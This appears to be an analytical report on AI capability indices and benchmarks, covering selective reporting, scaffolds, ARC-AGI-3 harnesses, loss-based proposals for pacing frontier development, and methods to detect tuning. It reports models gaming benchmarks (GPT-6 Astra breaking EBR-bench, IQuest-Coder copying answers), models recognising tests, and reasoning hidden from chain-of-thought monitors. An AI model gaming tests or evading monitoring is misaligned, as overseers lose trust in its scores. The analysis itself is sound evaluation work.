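The ECI doesn't require results from every benchmark for every model, and some of its scores come from developers' own reports. Developers usually know a model's scores before they decide which ones to publish, so the gaps could push the estimates in one direction, whereas random gaps would only make them less precise.

Suppose eight benchmarks are equally difficult and have a slope of 0.1. A model would score 35%, 40%, 45%, 48%, 52%, 55%, 60% and 65% on them, an average of 50%. If its developer publishes only the four highest scores, the average of the published results is 58%. With the original fitting method, and with the difficulties held fixed, this makes the model's ECI too high by

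ln(0.58 / 0.42) / 0.1 ≈ 3.2 points

Every published score in this example is correct. The error comes entirely from the four missing ones.

Selective reporting can also lower the ECI of other developers' models, because unusually good scores make a benchmark look easier than it is.

To limit the problem, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. If it ran two of the four missing benchmarks in the example and got 35% and 48%, the average would fall to 52.5% and the error to 1 point. This protection depends on access to the model, so Epoch AI can't run its own tests on one that a company uses only internally.

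Developers seem to report their GPQA scores accurately. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores with its results for leading models from 2023 to 2025, and most matched closely. The comparison covers only scores that developers chose to publish, so it can't show which results they left out.

Comparisons with rival models leave more room for choice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a November 2026 comparison in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI used its second-highest reasoning setting for Astra and the highest one for Fable, which makes Fable look expensive. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. If Fable scored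 40 points higher or lower on those nine than on the rest, including them would change its score by about 3 points.

The AA Index largely avoids selective reporting. It has a fixed list of components, and Artificial Analysis runs them itself, so a developer can't drop the ones its model is bad at.

### How scaffolds and providers change a score

To do most of the tasks in current benchmarks, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the best score on that benchmark rose by only 6 points in the half year before OpenAI abandoned it. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, particularly for weaker models.

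An evaluator can give every model the same simple scaffold, which makes comparisons easier, or use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what a model can do with good support. Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. Even an evaluator that uses one scaffold for every model eventually has to improve it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade in February 2026, so a model tested after the upgrade may have an advantage over one tested before.

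Prompt wording matters less on simpler tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, and repeated runs with the same setup varied by about as much.

For open-weight models, the company that hosts the model can make a much bigger difference to the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's results for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond with 15 providers. The model scored around 80% with the best provider and below 40% with the worst, although all of them were supposedly running the same model.

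Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty answers or cut the model off before it finished. Amazon's service didn't receive the instruction for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers to show how providers differ, but it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. It also found that providers ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An open-weight model's scores are therefore least reliable just after its release, when people are most interested in them.

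A developer's own interface can also raise its model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A model has to work out how each game behaves, and it gets a perfect score only if it completes every level in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests models with two kinds of software, and scores differ greatly between them. The table combines scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) with one from ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from an adapted setup, because its standard score is lower.

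| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted setup changes which model ranks first and shrinks the gap between first and last place from 31 points to 2.5, mainly by letting models retain more information between moves. In the standard setup, a model retains only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories.

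OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. One setting kept the model's reasoning, which the software had been discarding, so the model no longer had to work out the game again after every action. The other summarized the history. Previously, the model could not see its earliest moves once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters.

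The software used to run GPT-6 Astra affected its score more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest reasoning setting and 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning turned off. The adapted run cost about $23,500, compared with $26,100 for the standard run.

### When an adapted setup is fair

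An adapted setup fairly measures what customers can do with a model if they can use the same setup. This is OpenAI's main argument, and it is a good one here because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already keep the model's reasoning and summarize long conversations. A buyer who plans to use those products would learn little from a test that turns both features off.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. That is reasonable, but discarding private reasoning does the most harm to models trained to rely on it. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older interface that lacked some useful features.

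Comparing models in adapted setups is fair only if every developer can adapt the software for its own model and nobody designs it around the test's particular puzzles. Each model should also get the same number of attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built software that has a model write out each game's rules as a program and plan with it. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games this way, but the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Even if the model stayed the same, that rule would raise the average from 80 to 90 for a system that scores 100 half the time and 60 otherwise.

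The clearest mistake is to compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of software.

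Settings can also decide which model leads a composite. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the AA Index at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it drops to 62 and ties with its rivals, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its lead is therefore irrelevant to someone who can't afford the highest setting.

### Flaws in the test

Some models get high scores because the test environment contains the answers. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that the test environment apparently included the projects' full history, with later fixes, and the model copied solutions from it. The result attracted attention for days before a developer discovered the mistake. Training didn't cause the problem, so searching the training data wouldn't have found it.

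EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of learning from experience, has models play the same board game repeatedly and take notes. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the designers chose a relatively obscure game so that models were unlikely to have memorized it. But in October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break the benchmark.

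Finding such a loophole takes a different skill from the one EBR-bench is supposed to measure. If a model gains points this way, a higher score is no longer evidence that it learns on the job. Stronger models are also more likely to find loopholes, so a test that worked well for one generation of models may not work for the next.

### Which errors cancel in a composite

Some of these errors largely cancel out in an average, and others add up. The table applies the AA Index 5.0.1 weights to several errors whose sizes are made up.

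| Error | Effect on components | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Typically 3 points up or down on all nine | Typically 1.1 points up or down |
| Developer picks the best of 27 equally good versions by index score | Mostly small and mixed | 2.1 points up |
| Developer reports the best of 27 runs separately for each component | 6 points up on all nine | 6 points up |
| Scaffold happens to suit the model | 5 points up on the five components that involve office software, coding or a command line | 3 points up |
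| Provider cuts off 5% of the correct answers of a model that should score 60 | 3 points down on all nine | 3 points down |
| Model exploits a flaw in one test | 20 points up on a component with a weight of 10% | 2 points up |

The second and third rows differ because a version that is lucky on one component is usually unlucky on another. A developer that has to choose one version for the whole index can benefit only from the luck that remains when the component scores are combined, while one that picks a separate run for each component can benefit from luck on all of them. Artificial Analysis prevents both kinds of selection by running the benchmarks itself, but a composite built from developers' reported scores is open to both.

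The ECI has a milder version of the third row built in, because it uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings. If five settings are equally good and the noise is 2 points, the best result will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A model with results at only one setting does not get this increase. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra may show this effect. In the adapted setup, its best score of 99.9% came from the third-highest of six reasoning settings, while the highest setting scored 98.6%.

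Provider errors can change a ranking because they mostly affect open-weight models, whereas an error that affects every model equally, such as a test that is too easy for all of them, hardly changes it. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, a drop in score from 60% to 57% lowers a model's ECI by about 1.2 points. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a three-month lag corresponds to 7 ECI points. At that rate, the drop alone would make open-weight models appear about two weeks further behind.

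## Using an index to pace AI development

An error of a few points in a composite score would matter much more if the score determined when a developer had to stop training stronger models. In late 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic discussed limits of this kind, under which AI companies would stop at agreed levels of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. The two companies disagree about how to measure those levels.

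### The proposals

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the idea in November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going past it, then set later limits the same way. Pachocki would base the limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, together with other measurements. One requirement might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date.

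Both companies want to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build their own successors and people no longer control the process. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Anthropic has also announced a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company would start pretraining its next flagship model at least six weeks late but continue smaller experiments, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay because nobody outside saw the original date. An auditor could at least measure a model against a capability limit.

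AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simpler option, in which the US government orders a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A pause requires no agreed scale of capability, but someone would have to decide which changes count as improvements.

### What loss measures

As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of p, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, over all N tokens:

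L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity is e^L, and OpenAI reports L itself, which it calls log-perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The table gives this probability for the levels Pachocki mentions, which OpenAI measured on a private sample of its own code.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
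|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Benchmarks saturate and need replacing, but developers have tracked loss since the earliest language models. The best argument for limiting loss is that it might restrain a dangerous skill that no index includes, since better text prediction has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody was testing for. But researchers matched abilities to loss levels only after the abilities appeared, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear at 0.70, so a regulator couldn't tell from the loss figure which danger to prepare for.

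Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they test on different text and split it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the document might still resemble one developer's training data more than the other's.

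Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows its floor. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence, so equally spaced limits could become harder to justify as models improve.

### Where loss and the index disagree

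Loss also leaves out everything a model gains from post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection in his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks a limit needs other measures besides loss, including composites such as the ECI.

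As evidence, he compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column adds public ECI scores that Epoch AI calculated around the end of 2025.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
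| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but their AECI scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. The public index ranks the models in the same order, and its uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so this comparison doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

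Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based only on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

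A limit on pretraining alone could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that flawed training environments can teach models to chase scores or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He points out that Anthropic's larger recent models did better on an automated test of misaligned behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. This is weak evidence that pretraining is the safer way to improve a model, because there are only four models, they may differ in more than size, and Kaplan acknowledges that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

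Loss still has two advantages over an index. Developers can measure it before post-training, whereas they can get an index score only once a capable model exists, and by then the company may already be using the model internally. Loss may also indicate how easy a model is to monitor. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Two models with the same ECI could therefore carry different risks if one has to write out its reasoning and the other doesn't.

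Kaplan would combine an ECI limit with other measures, rather than simply substitute it for a loss limit. He would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, place outside auditors in companies, and delay using new frontier models to build their successors.

### Incentives to understate capability

Developers normally want high scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look weaker. Kaplan argues that this would be expensive with an index, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. A developer can make a base model's loss look worse at little cost, since customers use only the finished model built on it. By Goodhart's law, loss would probably become less informative once a limit depended on it.

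The argument works well for general-purpose models sold to the public, because customers would notice if such a model were weak and independent evaluators can test it.

The argument that companies won't understate their scores because they need customers is much less convincing for models they keep for their own use. A company can't lose customers over a low score on an unreleased model, and outsiders can't test the model without the company's permission. The company can still benefit from a strong model in its own research without publishing a high score. These models matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a company may use them to build the next generation. Unless auditors have access to them, an index limit would depend largely on the company's honesty.

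A system that was excellent at designing training methods but ordinary at everything else would get a modest index score, even if its developer hid nothing. A general model could also reach the limit by getting better at office work, even if its most dangerous skills hadn't changed.

A model could also get better at skills the index doesn't test, such as self-replication and evading oversight, without moving closer to the limit. Customers don't pay for those skills, so the threat of losing sales with a worse product is no safeguard here. Direct tests of the kind Kaplan proposes would partly address this problem.

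### The AECI and the public ECI

Anthropic calculates the AECI with a modified version of Epoch AI's method. According to a set of public notes on Epoch AI, the version Anthropic used to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model included about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Another page of these notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the method can score a model from any subset of the tests, so Anthropic can put unreleased models on the same scale as public ones.

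The internal tests make it harder for other developers to tune their models toward the index. But outsiders can't check whether those tests are fair or what they measure, and Anthropic both chooses the tests and builds many of the models. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so the data give only a rough estimate of their relative difficulty. AECI and ECI scores therefore aren't directly comparable, even though they look alike.

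Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the AECI and 174 on the public ECI, a gap of 5.4 points. For the older models in Kaplan's comparison, the two indices differ by no more than about 2 points. The top score in Epoch AI's table rose from about 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, the gap for Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress. A limit of 175 would apply to Fable 5.2 if it were based on the AECI, but not if it were based on the public ECI.

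Anthropic also used unequal settings for Claude and OpenAI models, so small differences between the two companies on the AECI should be interpreted cautiously. The public index has a similar problem. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000, while OpenAI's models appear at levels such as "high" or "xhigh." It is not obvious which token limit matches which level.

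A legal limit would also need a rule for uncertain scores. The uncertainty range for o3 in Epoch AI's table is 143.9 to 148.9. If the limit were 147, o3 would be allowed based on its central estimate, but a cautious regulator might stop it because its true capability could be higher. The regulator would also have to fix the version of the index in advance, or new results for other models could push an unchanged model over the limit.

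### Using an index to detect acceleration

An index can also be used to warn that AI development is speeding up, and this use doesn't require an agreed limit. The usual method is to fit one straight line to the leading scores before some date and another to the leading scores after it. If the index rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 after, progress on that scale was 90% faster after it.

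That was the size of the acceleration Epoch AI found in the ECI from April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October of that year. Both roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI compared four measures, it found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, an updated version of the machine-learning benchmark. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the difference. If so, the 2024 acceleration was real but uneven, and a composite with more tests like WeirdML V2 would have shown less of it.

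Anthropic uses the slope of the AECI in its safety assessments to check whether AI is accelerating its own development. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, but Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. A single model that far ahead could be the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

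### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later data suggest more than a jump. For a review published in November, METR researchers examined internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated the speedup with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of it.

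Unreleased models make a large difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz says they rule out the explanation that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which one could argue from public models alone. The estimate also rose from about 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier report on a Haiku model to about 1.9.

Anyone combining released and unreleased models in one trend has to date them consistently. Suppose a company improves by a steady 14 points a year and releases each model three months after finishing it. If an analyst dates public models by release but internal ones by completion, the newest internal model will appear 3.5 points above the trend, although progress has not accelerated.

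dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that METR's AECI chart also fits a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. With Anthropic's earlier figures, a jump of 5.8 points plus a year at that slope adds about 28 points, close to the 29 points a year of METR's trend line. The two accounts are hard to tell apart after one year, but they would be about 8 points apart after another.

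Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

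METR also cautions that the measured acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks favor. Models' skill at optimizing programs might start improving twice as fast, while their skill at choosing research questions keeps improving at the old rate. The AECI would then rise more quickly, but research as a whole would speed up by less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. AI's share of the research bears more directly on self-improvement than an index does, though someone still has to decide how to count that share for a given project.

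### Why loss sped up more than the index

METR found a larger acceleration in loss than in the ECI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

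The ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's loss had hardly been falling. If it had been falling by 0.05 a year, the recent pace would be only about three times as fast. The ECI was already rising quickly in those years because of post-training, which left less room for a dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz also mentions measurement concerns, including a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

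gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller part for automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. If a backlog explains most of the change, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If automation is taking over, the fast pace could continue or increase, and developers would have only months to agree on a limit before their models passed it.

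## How to check an index and report more than its total

A composite score doesn't show whether a developer tuned the model toward the component tests. Outsiders can look for signs of tuning by comparing the model's scores on different sets of questions, though a gap in scores usually has more than one possible cause.

### Newly written twins of old tests

One approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to an old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

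The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then used human annotators to check the match. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

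Some models still scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but almost certainly not a drop of 8.

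Memorization probably explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to lose more points, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possible causes. The matching may be imperfect, GSM1k may be harder in some unmeasured way, or models may have become used to the style of GSM8K's problems. The results from human solvers make it less likely that GSM1k is harder, but people and models don't always find the same problems hard.

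A model whose score drops on the new test can still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model over 25 times its size. A model whose score doesn't drop may still have seen test problems in training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that did equally well on both tests, and Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

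GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024. Twins of current components would take much more work to write. A twin of AA-Briefcase, for example, would need new business projects with thousands of source files.

### Public and held-out questions

Keeping some of a benchmark's tasks private from the start takes less work than writing a second test later. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 private tasks held out from a larger set. Someone with access to both parts could compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks. These two sets of tasks should be more alike than two tests written years apart.

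Comparing public and private scores is most reliable if the designers divide the tasks at random. If they publish the easier ones, every model will do worse on the private part. Results from several models help detect this. Say one model scores 70% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones, while other models lose an average of 3 points. The private tasks are then probably about 3 points harder, which leaves 7 points of the first model's drop unexplained. If developers tuned the other models toward the public tasks too, this calculation understates the effect of tuning.

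Both parts also need enough questions. Epoch AI lets outsiders read models' answers to only ten FrontierMath questions, because the rest are private. On ten questions, the score of a model with a 50% success rate typically varies by about 16 points, so comparing it with the score on the private questions would reveal only very large gaps.

For more recent models, the best evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which open models were further behind on private tests than on public ones. But the private and public tests were different benchmarks rather than two parts of the same one, so the private tests may have covered skills that open models were worse at.

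Twins and held-out questions mainly detect leaked or memorized questions. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar office tasks, the model will improve on both the public and private parts of AutomationBench, so there will be no gap between the two scores.

### Residuals on later tests

A developer can't tune a model toward a test that doesn't exist yet. An analyst can therefore estimate a model's capability from older tests, use the ECI formula to predict its score on a test released later, and calculate the residual.

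Suppose the older tests give a model an ECI of 150. A new coding benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, so the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (150 − 155))) ≈ 38%

The model actually scores 24%, so the residual is −14 points. On the new result alone, its capability would be

155 + ln(0.24 / 0.76) / 0.1 ≈ 143.5

Under Epoch AI's Bayesian method with the noise setting s at 0.10, the typical deviation here is about 10 points. Even without tuning, a model would fall short by 14 points or more on about one test in 13, so this result isn't enough to conclude that tuning raised the model's ECI by 6.5 points.

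A real shortfall could also mean that the model is weak at coding. As *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, each benchmark responds more to some skills than to others. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, responds strongly to a model's ability as a coding agent and less to its mathematics. To tell tuning from specialization, the analyst needs more results. Here are the residuals of two invented models that did equally badly on the new coding test:

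| Test | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old coding test | +2 | −12 |
| Old mathematics test | −2 | +12 |
| New coding test | −14 | −14 |
| New mathematics test | −12 | +11 |

P scores lower than predicted on both new tests, which suggests that its older scores were inflated. Q scores lower than predicted on both the old and new coding tests but higher than predicted in mathematics, so it looks like a mathematics specialist. The new coding test alone would not distinguish the two models, because both score lower than predicted on it.

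Real models can show a steady pattern like Q's, such as the strength in software engineering that Epoch AI found in most generations of Claude. This pattern fits a lasting specialization better than tuning for one test, although a developer could also produce it by tuning for each new coding benchmark.

The pattern for P isn't conclusive either. A new benchmark's difficulty is estimated largely from models released after it, and developers may have tuned those models toward it. If they did, the test looks easier than it is, and every older model seems to fall short. An analyst should therefore compare P with other models released at the same time. The analyst should also leave the new tests out when estimating P's capability, because including them would lower the estimate and hide part of the shortfall.

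### Equal practice before testing

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove uneven practice rather than look for signs of it. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 open-weight models on the same practice examples before testing them, which produced 1,464 separately trained models.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With it, tau averaged 0.76, which means they agreed on 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

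The share of variation in scores explained by the first principal component also rose, from 70% to 86%. Some apparent specialization in ordinary benchmark tables may therefore come from uneven training on the kinds of task tested. Model Q, for example, might be able to code well but have had little training on the kind of coding task in the tests.

However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mostly short multiple-choice tests. The researchers also left out six benchmarks with anomalies in training, such as those on which more than 20% of the models failed to improve, which could make the method look more reliable than it is. It is unclear whether equal practice would also make rankings of the leading models on long agentic tasks agree more closely.

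The choice of practice material can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel trained the same base model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. Their own method, described earlier, uses one solved problem, and the choice of that problem changed the score by less than 1 point.

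Evaluators can rarely give proprietary models the same task-specific training as other models, and many benchmarks come without training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend that benchmark designers provide it. This would also make it easier to tune models to a benchmark, but tuned models would lose most of their advantage if evaluators trained every model on the same data.

### Whether the ranking depends on one component

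An index can also mislead when nobody has tuned a model, because its ranking may depend on one component or on the exact weights. A simple check is to leave out each part in turn. These two invented models have scores in the four categories of the AA Index:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Coding | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| Science | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| General | 64 | 58 | +6 |
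| **Average of all four** | **61** | **60** | **+1** |
| Without Knowledge Work | 58.0 | 59.3 | −1.3 |
| Without Coding | 61.3 | 58.0 | +3.3 |
| Without Science | 64.7 | 62.0 | +2.7 |
| Without General | 60.0 | 60.7 | −0.7 |

A leads overall, but B leads if the evaluator leaves out either Knowledge Work or General. B also leads if the weight of Coding rises from 25% to more than about 36% and the other three categories share the rest equally. If every possible set of four weights were equally likely, A would come first in about 62% of cases. If A had led in all four categories, it would have come first under any set of weights.

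This kind of check can't reveal an error that affects every component, or a skill that none of them tests. It also takes more work with the ECI, because leaving out a benchmark means recalculating the whole index. Outsiders can do this because Epoch AI publishes its code.

Some indices report such checks themselves. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) rate how AI models affect people's wellbeing. They examined how comparisons between models change when benchmarks are weighted or selected differently, and their public platform lets readers trace a total back to individual measures and conversations. They also report beneficial and harmful behavior separately. The ten models they tested showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1%, a difference that a single average would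 hide.

### Stating the right uncertainty

A score's margin of error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions that the test represents.

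The two can have very different margins of error. Imagine a model that always solves the same 60% of the 66 tasks in a benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and repeating the test would add nothing. But another 66 tasks of the same kind might suit it better or worse, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 66) ≈ 6 percentage points

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers mostly need generalized accuracy, because they won't be giving the model the benchmark's own tasks. But that figure applies to them only if their work resembles the benchmark, because its margin of error doesn't cover differences such as that between a test of open-source coding and a bank's own software.

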